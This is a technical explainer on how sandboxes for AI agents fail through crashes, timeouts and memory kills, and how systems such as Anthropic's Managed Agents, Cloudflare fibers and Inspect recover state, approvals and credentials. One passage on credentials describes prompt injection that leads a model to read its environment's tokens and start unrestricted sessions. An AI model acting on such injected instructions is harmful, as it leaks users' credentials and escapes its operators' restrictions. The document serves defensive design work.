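# Sandboxes for AI agents that crash, time out or run out of memory: recovering without losing work or safety

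## What an agent's sandbox holds and how it fails

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Agents edit code, install packages, start servers and send requests to other companies' services. A long job can take hundreds of rounds. Few people want a model's commands to run without restriction on their own machines, so the commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and programs.

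Sandboxes fail when they run out of memory, hang, or the computer running them becomes unavailable. Recovery means getting the agent running again from whatever remains. This is harder than restarting an ordinary program because the agent has usually changed things in several places by the time of the failure, and those places don't all fail together.

### The parts, and two ways to arrange them

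The model only produces text, including tool calls, which are requests to run a shell command, edit a file or contact a service. An ordinary program called the harness sends the conversation to the model, carries out the tool calls that come back, and adds the results to the conversation. Each pass through this loop is a turn. The harness often handles administrative jobs too. In OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, it handles approvals, tracing and recovery as well as the loop, while the model's commands read files, write files and install software in the sandbox.

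Developers put the harness in one of two places. The first is inside the sandbox, where they communicate with it over the network. The advantage, according to Chase (2026) in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, is that the agent runs just as it would on a developer's laptop, with direct access to the files. But if the container fails, the harness fails too, and any part of the conversation not copied elsewhere is lost. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, began with this layout for its hosted agents, and *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when a container failed, the session was lost. The layout remains common, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026).

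The alternative is to run the harness on a separate server and let it call the sandbox over the network, like any other tool. If the container dies, the harness receives a failed tool call and the conversation survives. The network adds some delay to each command. The harness can still crash, and the sandbox may then keep running with nothing controlling it.

Where the harness runs also affects security. Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, points out that when the harness is inside the sandbox, no part of the agent can have more privileges than its shell. The model's commands can reach passwords, permission settings and logs, so a permission file found in the container after a crash is weak evidence of what a human permitted.

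### Five places where state lives

The conversation record comes first because the harness cannot resume without it. It holds the instructions, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that removing turns from the prompt does not undo a file write or an outbound request. Removed text can also still affect the model's output, because the servers that run the model keep cached calculations for text it has already processed. The same paper cites an audit in which cached calculations from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request.

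A sandbox also holds files, including the project the agent is working on, the packages it has installed and the settings it has changed. Files are the easiest thing to save in a checkpoint, a copy from which work can continue. But a checkpoint may not include every file the agent can access. Snapshots in OpenAI's system, for example, skip remote storage that the sandbox has mounted, although it looks like any other folder to the agent.

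Running programs hold state in memory that no file contains, so restoring a sandbox's files does not restore that state. For example, a database may have rows it has not yet written to disk, and a Python session may hold data that took an hour to load.

External effects are changes held by services outside the sandbox, such as a payment, an email or a row in somebody else's database. Rollback, which returns saved state to an earlier checkpoint, does not undo them. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) defines the "outside world" in its formal model as whatever agent rollback does not directly restore. Some services keep old versions and can restore them. For the others, *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) prescribes compensation, a new action that reverses the earlier one, as a refund reverses a charge.

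The last category is safety state, which consists of permissions, human approvals, the results of checks, and the logs that let someone reconstruct events later. There is no standard place to store it. OpenAI saves approvals in the same object as the model's messages, while *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* draws the control and audit logs outside all the stores that the agent can read and write. Safety state is listed separately because an old copy of it can do harm beyond the lost work that an old source file usually causes. For example, it may include a permission that the user has since withdrawn.

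Moving the harness out of the container protects the conversation record, and the safety state if the harness keeps it. Programs still die with the container, files survive only if their disk does, and outside services keep running. After a partial restore, the states of these parts can also be inconsistent with each other. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, requires that the agent learn what a restore has changed, because the history of tool calls may describe effects that no longer exist.

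### Crashes, timeouts and memory kills

Failures differ in what they leave for the surviving program to observe, and that is usually less than one would like.

When a program crashes, it stops and loses the contents of its memory. Other programs communicating with it may get an error code, a broken connection or nothing. *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1979) models a crash as an event that resets a processor to a standard state, with no memory of what it was doing, so recovery has to work from the disk and from messages to other machines. The paper concludes that it is usually impossible, during recovery, to find out whether a particular action had completed. It can also be hard to tell what crashed. In Anthropic's original single-container design, engineers outside the container could see only the event stream, where a harness bug, a dropped network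 packet and a dead container all looked the same.

A timeout means only that no answer arrived within the limit. The work may never have started, may still be running, or may have finished with its reply lost on the way back. *Agent libOS* (2026), a research system for running agents, has a strict rule that a missing response, a timeout or the death of a process never counts as evidence that an action did not happen.

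An out-of-memory kill is the operating system's forced ending of processes when memory reaches a limit. On Linux the limit often applies to a control group, a set of processes that the system manages together; the kernel's reference for the mechanism is Heo (2015), *Control Group v2*. The kernel may kill only one process in the group, so a build can lose its compiler while the script that called the compiler keeps running. The kernel change *mm, oom* introduced a setting called memory.oom.group because killing a random task can leave the workload inconsistent. With the setting on, the kernel kills the whole group, which loses more work but makes recovery simpler. A harness outside the sandbox may not be able to tell whether the kernel killed one process or the whole group. If the kernel killed only a helper process, the command that needed it might report an ordinary error or continue without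 it.

### An upgrade cut off halfway

Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to upgrade a library in a software project, test the result and announce the new release to subscribers. The maintainer approves one announcement. Before the agent starts work, the harness saves a checkpoint of the conversation, the files and the approval. The agent then starts a test server in the background, and the tests pass.

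In its next turn, the model requests two actions at once. One has the package manager rewrite the lock file, which lists the exact version of every library the project uses, and the other sends the announcement. The harness dies while both are under way, and the package manager dies with it, but the test server keeps running.

| Where the state lives | What a new harness finds | What is still unknown |
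|---|---|---|
| Conversation record | Two requests without results | Whether either action finished |
| Files | A lock file that breaks off partway | Which other files the package manager had already changed |
| Running programs | A test server that still occupies its port | Whether it has the old library in memory or the new one |
| Outside services | Nothing: the reply had nowhere to go | Whether subscribers received the announcement |
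| Safety state | An approval for one announcement | Whether the agent has used it up |

The new harness can fix some of this after a brief inspection. It can regenerate the lock file, and it can stop the server and start another. But nothing inside the sandbox shows whether the announcement went out. The harness can find that out only from the service, if the service provides a way to check.

*Belayer* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agents in training, notes that repeating actions from an ambiguous state may duplicate their effects, while dropping them may lose effects that the model has already seen. Belayer avoids the worst of this problem by preventing its agents from changing external systems. That restriction is sensible in training but unworkable for an agent whose job is to make an announcement.

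### Two ideas from older systems

Databases faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, and the lasting solution was write-ahead logging, which records an intended change in storage that survives a crash before making the change. Lampson and Sturgis illustrate the danger with two accounts that hold $10 and $15. A program moving $5 from the first to the second crashes between its two writes, leaving $5 and $15, with $5 missing. Their remedy is to record both intended writes and mark the set as committed with a single final write before changing the accounts. If the program crashes before the commit mark, the accounts are unchanged. If it crashes afterward, recovery can safely repeat the writes until they are complete, because "set the balance to $20" gives the same result however often it runs. The name write-ahead logging comes from the database researcher Jim Gray, whose *Notes on data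 base operating systems* (1978) already referred readers to an IBM manual for a short description of the technique. *The Recovery Manager of the System R Database Manager* (Gray, McJones and colleagues, 1981) describes its use in an experimental database whose log kept the old and new value of each record, so that a restart could undo unfinished transactions and redo committed ones. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) gives the strict wording, which requires the log records for a change to be on stable storage before the changed data may replace the previous version there.

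*Agent libOS* applies this approach to agents' tool calls and distinguishes three cases after a crash. If the log holds no intent, the action was never sent. If the log holds an intent but the system can certify that the action was never sent, recovery can safely abandon it. If sending may have begun, the outcome stays unknown until the service supplies proof. The log therefore limits the uncertainty to the moments around sending, which is where the unanswered announcement falls. Gray and colleagues found the same limit with a cash drawer. Once the system has committed to opening the drawer, only a new, compensating transaction can make up for the effect. A database can redo a logged change exactly, but a model that runs a task again may produce a different output, so *Tracking State Footprints* proposes also logging every model output and tool response.

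The second idea is crash-only software. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) ask why a program that must survive crashes anyway should have any other way of stopping. In their design, to stop a component is to crash it and to start it is to run recovery. In their informal measurements, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 after a forced crash, with no important data lost. Their stronger argument is that recovery code that runs only in emergencies gets little exercise and tends to be unreliable, whereas in their design it runs at every start. The design requires all important lasting state to live in dedicated stores outside the program, every call to have a time limit, and each request to carry a note of whether repeating it is harmless. When a call times out, the caller assumes failure and a recovery agent may crash and restart the unresponsive component, which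 at least puts it in a known state. This suggests that an agent's harness should always begin by reading the record and inspecting the sandbox, whether or not the previous harness finished properly. But Candea and Fox confined their argument to systems inside one data center, under one administration, with mostly short tasks. An agent may work for hours, and the announcement service belongs to somebody else, so nobody on the agent's side can restart it to put it in a known state.

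### Keeping the work and keeping the restrictions

Recovery aims to keep the agent's work, so that an hour of upgrading and testing doesn't have to be repeated, and to keep its restrictions in force, so that it has no more freedom after a crash than before. A careful restart usually does both.

Keeping the work conflicts with staying safe in the case of the announcement. Restoring the checkpoint is the obvious way to keep the work, and it recovers a clean set of files and a coherent conversation, but it also restores the approval as unused. If the first request did get through, the resumed agent now has what looks like valid permission to make the same announcement again, and subscribers get it twice. That is embarrassing, and the same error with a payment would be much worse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that persist over long periods, lists restoring authority that has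 already been used among the failures of recovery.

Treating the approval as spent prevents the duplicate. But if the first request never arrived, the release goes unannounced, and an agent working overnight waits until the maintainer checks. *Agent libOS* tends toward this approach. After contact with a service, it returns a reserved permission only when it can certify that the action never started.

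Recovery can restore the files from the checkpoint but keep the latest version of the permissions. If the maintainer had withdrawn the agent's network access after the checkpoint, the withdrawal would still apply. This method does not establish whether the announcement was sent, because even the latest version of the approval may be out of date. The harness could have stopped after sending the request but before marking the approval as used.

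Little research addresses this conflict. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found only 27 with a rollback mechanism. It found none that measured how well a system rolls back its tools' effects after the permission behind them has lapsed.

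## Keeping the record outside the parts that crash: Anthropic's Managed Agents

The obvious way to protect a conversation record from a failing sandbox is to store it elsewhere. Anthropic rebuilt its hosted agent service, Managed Agents, around this idea, and its engineers described the change in April 2026. Their account covers the old and new designs and names the calls between the parts, so readers can trace how a crash affects the system.

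### The single container

At first the harness, the sandbox and the session record, which logs everything the agent has done, shared one container, so nobody had to design interfaces between them. But each container became what system administrators call a pet, a machine that someone has to repair because it can't be replaced. When a container failed, the session record was lost.

Containers that hung were a different problem, because the event stream didn't show engineers which part had failed. They needed to know, because a dropped packet requires a reconnection, a harness bug may recur after a restart, and a dead container means the work is gone. An engineer had to open a shell inside the container to find the cause, but the container often held a user's data too, so Anthropic concluded that it effectively had no way to debug these failures.

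### The new design, call by call

The new design separates the session log, the harness and the sandbox, so that each can fail without taking the others down. Five calls do most of the work:

- `execute(name, input)` runs a tool and returns a string. The harness uses it for the sandbox just as it would for any other tool.
- `provision({resources})` builds a new sandbox from a standard recipe.
- `emitEvent(id, event)` adds an event to the session log while the harness works.
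- `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness for an existing session.
- `getSession(id)` fetches the log, so that the new harness can resume from the last event.

Nothing in the harness has to survive a crash, which makes it similar to the crash-only software of Candea and Fox. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness may replace older parts with a summary. The original events stay in the log, and the harness can retrieve them with `getEvents()`. A replacement harness therefore doesn't have to rely on its predecessor's summary.

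### A dead sandbox and a dead harness

In the library upgrade example, suppose the sandbox dies while the package manager is rewriting the lock file. The harness, which is waiting for `execute` to return, catches the failure as a tool-call error and passes it to the model. If the model retries, `provision` can build another container. Anthropic's design handles this case well, as long as the model doesn't assume the new container is in the same state as the old one. The error doesn't show how far the command got. That hardly matters for a lock file that was lost with the container, but it would matter if the command had already contacted an outside service.

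Suppose the harness dies instead, just after a command in the sandbox has sent the announcement and before `emitEvent` has recorded the result. Anthropic's *Reference* lists an agent's tool call and its result as separate events, so the log can contain the first without the second. A new harness starts, fetches the session and finds a tool call with no result at the end of the log. The log would be the same if the old harness had died before starting the command or while the command was running.

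The April account gives no rule for this situation beyond resuming from the last event. The sandbox is still alive, so the new harness can at least look for changed files and running programs. It needs reconciliation for the announcement, which means querying the service to find out what happened.

Even this assumes that the harness records each tool call before carrying it out. Anthropic's engineers say that the harness writes events during the loop, but not whether it writes them before or after the call. If it writes them after, a crash could leave an action with no trace in the log, which write-ahead logging is designed to prevent.

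A client that loses its connection to a dropped packet can now recover by opening a new stream, listing the full history and skipping the events it has already seen, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that the service also reports whether a session is running, waiting for input, retrying after a temporary error or permanently over. An engineer can therefore check a session's status without opening a shell that has access to a user's data.

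### Credentials outside the sandbox

In the single container, the model's code ran next to the access tokens for the user's repositories and services. This made prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, especially dangerous. The attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain the tokens, and could then use them to start new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic's engineers call narrower tokens an obvious mitigation, but one that assumes there are things the model can't do with limited access, and models keep improving.

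Anthropic instead moved the tokens so that the agent doesn't handle them. For Git, the setup process uses the token to copy the repository and configure its connection to the remote server. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token. For other tools, the tokens are stored in a vault. A proxy outside the sandbox looks up the right credential for the session and makes the call, and the harness never receives the credential either. Anthropic later extended the vaults to command-line programs. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes sandboxes that contain only a placeholder for each key, and customers specify the domains that the key can reach. OpenAI also uses placeholders, which a network proxy replaces with the secret on requests to approved hosts.

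This makes a sandbox cheaper to lose. A failed container leaves no vault keys on a disk that someone may later inspect, and its replacement can get the same access without anyone copying keys into it. (Secrets that the user puts in the sandbox are another matter.)

However, hiding a key doesn't prevent its use. If the harness abandons a sandbox that is still running, the proxy may keep authenticating that sandbox's requests. Someone has to cut off the old sandbox, which is called fencing, and the April account doesn't describe how this is done. The problem also arises when customers run the sandboxes on their own machines, where a program called a worker claims a session from a queue and carries out its commands. Under the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, another worker can reclaim a session when the first stops responding, and some of the sample code sets the threshold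 at two seconds. But a network fault can make a worker stop responding while its command is still running. The guide does warn customers to keep their organization's API key off the worker's machine, where the agent's commands could read it.

### A faster start

Anthropic also reports that the new design responds faster. In the old design, each session had to start a container, copy the repository and fetch waiting events before the model could produce anything, even if the session never ran a command. In the new one, the model can start once the service has read the log. The median time to first token, the wait between accepting a job and producing the first piece of a reply, fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which describes the slow cases, fell by more than 90%.

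These are large improvements, but Anthropic gives no absolute times, and the figures measure how fast a session starts, not how fast it recovers. In April, the harness requested a sandbox only when it needed one. According to Anthropic's *Start a session*, the system now begins preparing the sandbox as soon as a customer creates the session, so that the first command doesn't have to wait.

### What the recipe and the log leave out

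The standard recipe is a configuration that Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* calls an environment. It lists the packages to install and the network addresses the sandbox may reach. A new container built from it after a crash won't have the files the agent edited or the test server it started. Its packages may also differ, because customers don't have to pin exact versions and Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of an environment. Even a slight difference could mislead an agent that is testing a library upgrade.

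According to its June 2026 post, Anthropic does checkpoint the container when a session goes idle, meaning that it has stopped and is waiting for input. The *Claude Managed Agents overview* also includes sandbox state in what the service stores. But if a container crashes in the third hour of uninterrupted work, its last checkpoint, if there is one, would seem to date from before that work began.

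OpenAI is more explicit about the gap in its own service. Its *Sandbox lifecycle*, which covers sandboxes that customers run themselves, warns that reusing an environment's ID does not restore its files and that a disconnection does not restart a killed command. A turn can also complete even if one of its tools failed, so a completed turn doesn't prove that its commands worked. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that input waiting when a process crashed will be recovered, and it tells customers to check the outcome before resending anything.

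The session log records model calls, tool calls and results, but not everything needed to reconstruct a whole run, which Anthropic's June post says is possible at any point. Its thinking events show that the model was making progress but leave out the reasoning, and previews of half-generated replies are never saved in the history. The larger omission is anything programs do without reporting it. If the agent starts a server in the background, the log contains the command and its output, but not what the server wrote to disk ten minutes later. An operator can also destroy the record by accident, because deleting a session permanently removes its events, its sandbox and the files it produced.

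### Other ways to resume

Other systems keep different things outside the part that crashes. Cloudflare runs agents as small server programs, each with its own database, and its *Durable execution* describes recoverable tasks for them called fibers. Durable-execution engines such as Temporal, Dapr and Restate record a program's steps and use the record to return to where it stopped. Schneider's *Introducing Dapr Durable Execution for goose* describes connecting Dapr to goose, an open-source agent. van Dongen's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (2026), published by Restate's makers, argues for Restate's finer-grained replay. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, takes periodic checkpoints, which UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* describes in detail.

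| System | What it saves | When | What runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents | The event log, and the container of an idle session | Events during the loop, the container at idle | A failed command, if the model requests it again |
| Cloudflare fibers | Data chosen by the developer | Whenever the code calls `stash()` | Whatever the developer's recovery function runs |
| Dapr with goose | Finished turns, alongside goose's saved conversation | After each turn | The interrupted turn |
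| Restate | The result of each recorded step | After each step | The program's code, with saved results standing in for finished steps |
| Inspect | The agent's state, chosen folders and the event history | By default every 500,000 tokens, between turns | Everything since the last complete checkpoint |

Cloudflare built fibers because it routinely evicts these programs, stopping them and clearing their memory. It does so after roughly 70 to 140 seconds without requests or open connections, when a scheduled task runs past 15 minutes, and once or twice a day for code updates and restarts. A signal every 30 seconds prevents the first kind of eviction but not the others, so an agent that works all day will probably lose its memory at least once.

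When a fiber starts, it adds a row to the program's database. Each call to `stash()` replaces the saved data in that row and returns only after the database has the new version. After an eviction, the next request or a stored alarm wakes the program. Cloudflare then finds the leftover row and calls `onFiberRecovered` with the task's name and the last saved data. The original function no longer exists in memory, so the developer has to write separate code to continue the task. Cloudflare deletes the row afterward even if the recovery function failed, which is risky because that function seldom runs.

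In Cloudflare's example, a research task saves its progress after each of three steps. If the task is evicted after a step ends but before its `stash()`, the step runs again. Managed Agents has the same gap between running a command and logging its result. According to Cloudflare's *Durable recovery*, Think, the company's framework for chat agents, handles this gap by marking any tool call without a result as an error before the next model call, so that the model does not silently run it again. This is better than resending the request, but the call may have succeeded, and a model that reads "error" may well try again. Developers can replace the default message, and one saying that the outcome is unknown would be more accurate.

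A saved conversation can also outlast the files it describes. By default, Cloudflare stops a sandbox container after 10 idle minutes, and the next request gets a fresh container with none of the earlier files or programs. An agent that waits longer than that for a human's approval could lose the files it was working on.

Replay resumes closer to the point of failure. Van Dongen's example is a tool that calls an outside service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process dies after sending the email, restarting from an earlier checkpoint repeats all three actions. A replay engine runs the code again but returns the recorded results of the first two, so only the database write happens. It also reuses the model's recorded replies. But if the process dies after the email service accepts the message but before the engine records it, replay sends the email again. Schneider acknowledges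 the same weakness in the Dapr integration, where it covers a whole turn, and says external effects in an interrupted turn need safeguards that make repetition harmless.

Several of van Dongen's other criticisms apply to any system that resumes from saved state. A crashed process can't restart itself, so something outside it has to detect the crash. A process presumed dead may resume and write to the same session as its replacement. The code may also change before the agent resumes. Suppose a fraud tool used to score transactions from 0 to 10, and a new version scores them from 0 to 100. An agent that resumes after the update could treat an old score of 10, the most suspicious possible, as safe. Restate finishes each run on the version of the code that started it. Managed Agents lets customers pin the version of an agent, but not the version of its environment.

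Published demonstrations of crash recovery tend to use mild failures. Schneider suggests that readers press Ctrl+C and run the program again. Agno, a framework for building agents, provides a more severe test. Its example starts an agent in a separate process, waits until the first batch of tool results is saved to the database, and then kills the process with a signal that allows no cleanup, much as an out-of-memory kill would. The run resumes from the saved batch. Without the setting that saves these checkpoints, a run killed partway leaves no record. However, the example's tools only simulate searches, so repeating one does no harm, and the example can't show whether recovery would duplicate a real action.

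Inspect's checkpoints are coarser. It never interrupts a turn to save, so a ten-minute command delays the next checkpoint by up to ten minutes. It writes the file that makes a checkpoint valid only after saving everything else, and it discards anything left by an interrupted save. That file serves the same purpose as Lampson and Sturgis's commit mark. To resume, Inspect runs the sandbox's setup script and restores the chosen folders into a fresh container. This does not recover running servers, open connections or the contents of memory, which require a snapshot of the running programs.

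Restoring files is also risky, because Inspect writes them with full administrator rights and the agent may have created them. Inspect therefore checks the snapshot first and refuses special files, such as programs that run with their owner's privileges. It also removes any symbolic links (files that point to other locations) that the container image placed in the folders being restored, because they could cause a restored file to end up outside those folders. If the agent creates a forbidden file in a saved folder, its run can't be resumed. That seems reasonable for an evaluation, where losing a run is better than restoring such a file into the new container.

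When a checkpoint fails, by contrast, Inspect logs a warning and continues the run by default. UK AISI describes durability as a nicety rather than a requirement for correctness. Users can limit the number of consecutive failures allowed, even to zero. When a run resumes, Inspect restores its main counts of tokens, cost, turns and time, so a crash doesn't give the agent a new budget. It doesn't restore limits that apply only to part of a run, and checkpoints from older versions of Inspect still resume with the counts at zero.

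## Running out of memory: AgentCgroup and Anthropic's benchmark test

A session log on another server survives a sandbox failure but doesn't prevent one. Operators have some control over out-of-memory failures, because they set the sandbox's memory limit and can influence which process is killed when the sandbox reaches it.

### Two limits and a choice of victim

A Linux control group can have two memory limits. When the group exceeds the soft limit, `memory.high`, the kernel delays the group's processes and makes them free memory, for example by dropping cached file data. Heo specifies that crossing this limit never causes a kill, and recommends it where a program outside the group can grant more memory or end the job. If the group reaches the hard limit, `memory.max`, and the kernel can't free enough memory, the out-of-memory killer ends a process in that group.

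When memory runs out, the kernel scores each process from 0 to 1,000, roughly according to the share of the allowed memory it uses, and kills the one with the highest score. The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_oom_score_adj(5)* describes a setting that adds a value from -1,000 to +1,000 to this score. A value of -1,000 exempts the process completely.

The process using the most memory often isn't the one causing the shortage. In the library upgrade example, suppose the sandbox has a hard limit of 2,000 MB. The test server holds a steady 1,100 MB, the test run has grown to 700 MB, and everything else takes up 200 MB. When the test run tries to allocate more, the kernel kills the server, because the server's score is about 550 and the test run's is about 350. The remaining tests fail because nothing answers on the server's port. Since these failures come right after the upgrade, the model may well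 undo it, even though the upgrade was fine. Adding 500 to the test run's score would have made the kernel kill the test run instead.

The group-kill setting, `memory.oom.group`, avoids this mixture of living and dead processes, except that it spares exempt ones. It works well only if the group contains the right processes. A user's bug report, *Linux OOM kills Cursor*, describes what can happen when the group is too broad. While an agent was working in the code editor Cursor, a program that checks scripts for mistakes grew to about 26 GiB on a machine with 31 GiB of memory. The kernel correctly killed the checker, but then systemd, which manages services on many Linux systems, killed every Cursor process in the same group. The user logged four such memory failures in one day. Cursor's support staff agreed that a runaway checker shouldn't bring down the editor and acknowledged a known gap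 in isolating child processes. In *Kills entire GNOME session (Linux)*, another Cursor user reported losing the whole desktop session and all unsaved agent work twice in a day.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents and found no memory limit per task, no accounting and no tool for reporting memory use. Without a limit, only the host's out-of-memory killer intervenes when memory runs out. It selects from all the processes on the machine and can stop an agent in the middle of an action, though the paper's tests didn't trigger such a kill.

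When signal 9 kills a process, the parent process receives the signal number but no record of whether the kernel sent it because memory ran out, or whether it came from an operator or a timeout. The kernel counts out-of-memory kills for each group in a file called `memory.events`, so a program on the host can detect one by comparing the count before and after a command. That information doesn't always reach the person who needs it. In a forum post, *Codex Cloud*, a user of OpenAI's hosted coding agent had learned only that "resource limits" had probably ended a job, and asked whether that meant memory, processor time, disk space or running time.

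### What coding agents use when nothing limits them

To set a limit, an operator needs to know how much memory agents use. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in February on one machine with 24 processor cores and 128 GB of memory. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark without setting any limits. They ran 111 tasks with the model GLM-4.7-Flash and repeated 33 of them with Claude Haiku 4.5, for a total of 144 runs, which they count as 144 tasks.

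Average processor use was below 14% of a single core, so memory determined how many agents the machine could hold. The harness, which ran inside the container, needed about 185 MB throughout. Test runs and package installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme case, a task on a medical imaging library, memory peaked at 4,060 MB against an average of 264 MB. The researchers took a reading once a second, and memory sometimes changed by as much as 2.9 GB between readings, so they may have missed shorter, higher peaks.

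With Haiku, 98.5% of the large bursts happened during tool calls, which suggests that a tool call is the right unit to control. With GLM, only 67.3% did, so control at that level could miss about a third of the bursts.

Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across tasks, depending mostly on what the commands did. Git commands added an average of 13.5 MB, while the 95th percentile for test runs with Haiku was 518 MB. The number of conversation rounds was almost useless for predicting the peak. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. This suggests that the last run of a task is a poor guide to the next, though they repeated only one task and the figures are for time, not memory.

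Agents also tend to repeat the same test command. In 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, the agent ran it at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. Memory built up over these repetitions, with up to 502 MB left unreleased. A command that fits within the memory limit on its first run may therefore be killed on its fifth. The study doesn't break down the leftover memory. Some of it may be cached file data, which counts toward a group's total but can be dropped by the kernel when memory runs short.

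### How many agents fit on one machine

Suppose an operator gives every agent on a 128 GB host the same hard memory limit. If we ignore the memory the host itself needs, the number of agents that fit depends heavily on which of the study's figures the operator uses as the limit.

| Limit per agent | Agents that fit | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB, the top of the range of peaks | 32 | Most of the memory is idle nearly all the time |
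| 2 GB | 64 | The kernel kills tasks with higher peaks |
| 264 MB, the average in the most extreme run | About 480 | The kernel kills most test runs |

Zheng and colleagues estimate that allocating for the peak wastes over 90% of the memory, because agents need their peak amount less than 2% of the time. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar waste on a 128 GB machine. When they reserved each task's full allowance, one set of scientific tasks never used more than a fifth of the memory in six hours. But the average is too low to use as a hard limit. In the medical imaging run, memory use fell back to about 230 MB between bursts, so a 264 MB limit would have left just 34 MB for whatever the agent ran next.

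The usual compromise is overcommitment, in which the operator gives each agent a generous limit and counts on few of them needing it at once. A hundred agents that all behave like the extreme run use 23 GB at rest, which leaves room for 27 full bursts. If each agent bursts 2% of the time, only two will be bursting at a typical moment. This assumes that the bursts are independent, and they may not be if an evaluation starts 100 similar tasks together. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested that case by submitting identical tasks at the same time. Without memory control, large numbers of them ran out of memory.

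### Slowing a command before killing it

AgentCgroup, which Zheng and colleagues built in response to their measurements, gives each shell command its own control group inside the agent's group.

1. A wrapper around the shell intercepts each command. It creates a child group and moves the command into it.
2. The model can declare in advance that a command will need a lot of memory or a little, and the wrapper sets the soft limit to match.
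3. If memory runs short, a small program inside the kernel delays the group's requests for more. If that isn't enough, it freezes the group. The kernel program can react within microseconds, whereas an ordinary monitoring program needs tens of milliseconds.
4. If the command dies anyway, or becomes too slow to be useful, the wrapper adds a message to its error output. This gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller attempt, such as running fewer tests.
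5. When the command ends, the wrapper records its peak memory and duration and removes the group.

The message in step 4 is the most useful part for recovery. Without it, the model isn't told why the command stopped and may just run it again. Freezing a process stops its memory use from growing, but doesn't free the memory it already holds for other processes to use.

The evaluation was small. Zheng and colleagues replayed three of their memory recordings at 50 times normal speed on a machine with 16 GB of memory, using a kernel with experimental patches. Together, the three needed about 1,233 MB but were given only 1,100 MB. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the two low-priority processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took only 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup made the high-priority process's slowest memory requests 29% faster.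 None of the recordings peaked above 421 MB, a tenth of the extreme case. The tests didn't involve a model, so they didn't establish whether an agent that receives the message will try something that needs less memory.

Two teams with competing systems tested AgentCgroup in November 2026, and both reported unfavorable results. On a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory, Zhang and colleagues found that AgentCgroup prevented out-of-memory kills but took 293.4 minutes to finish a batch of data-analysis tasks. The same batch took 43.4 minutes with no memory control, including retries after failures, and 7.9 minutes with TenonAgent. They attribute the delay to a fixed soft limit of 400 MB on commands classed as small. Commands that needed more kept hitting the limit, and the kernel repeatedly reclaimed memory that they were about to use again. Li and colleagues tested AgentCgroup's controller after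 adapting it to their own system, and it performed much like plain overcommitment.

Both tests replayed fixed sequences of commands, so again no model could read the message and change its plan, which is somewhat unfair to AgentCgroup. Still, the 293 minutes show that slowing a command is safe only if something eventually raises the limit or ends the command. Otherwise the harness may time out first, and a timeout can leave as much uncertainty as a kill.

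The two newer systems try to act before a command runs into problems. TideSand holds back the model's reply until the host has room for the command in it. This simplifies recovery because a command that hasn't started leaves nothing to clean up. If the host is overloaded anyway, TideSand can restore the sandbox to a checkpoint from before the command and rerun the command later. It did this for fewer than 0.5% of calls, but rerunning a command that had already sent a request to an outside service would send the request twice.

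TenonAgent queues commands according to their predicted memory use, and can dismantle a sandbox while the agent waits for the model. It first checks that no running program is still needed and that it has stored the files and a recovery record outside the sandbox. If any check fails, it keeps the sandbox. On a set of software tasks, 93.4% of the pauses between actions passed these checks. A pause in the library upgrade would fail them while the test server was running.

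### Anthropic's six resource settings

Memory limits also affect agents' benchmark scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's test cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed the container if it used more. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, and that the scores didn't match the public leaderboard. The leaderboard's sandbox provider let containers briefly exceed their allowance.

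In February 2026 Anthropic reported running the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It published error rates for three of the settings and reported that errors fell with each looser setting.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
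| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented kills but hardly changed the score, because most of the runs that were killed were already failing. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four because the agents were solving tasks they couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models first install a large set of Python packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. The limit therefore partly determines which approaches score well on a benchmark.

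The settings may have changed processor capacity as well as memory, so memory may not account for all six points. In a second experiment, Anthropic varied only memory, running 10 attempts at each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, another coding benchmark. Five times the usual memory raised scores by 1.54 points. The effect is small, but models on leaderboards are often only a few points apart, and Anthropic advises skepticism about differences below three points unless the configurations match.

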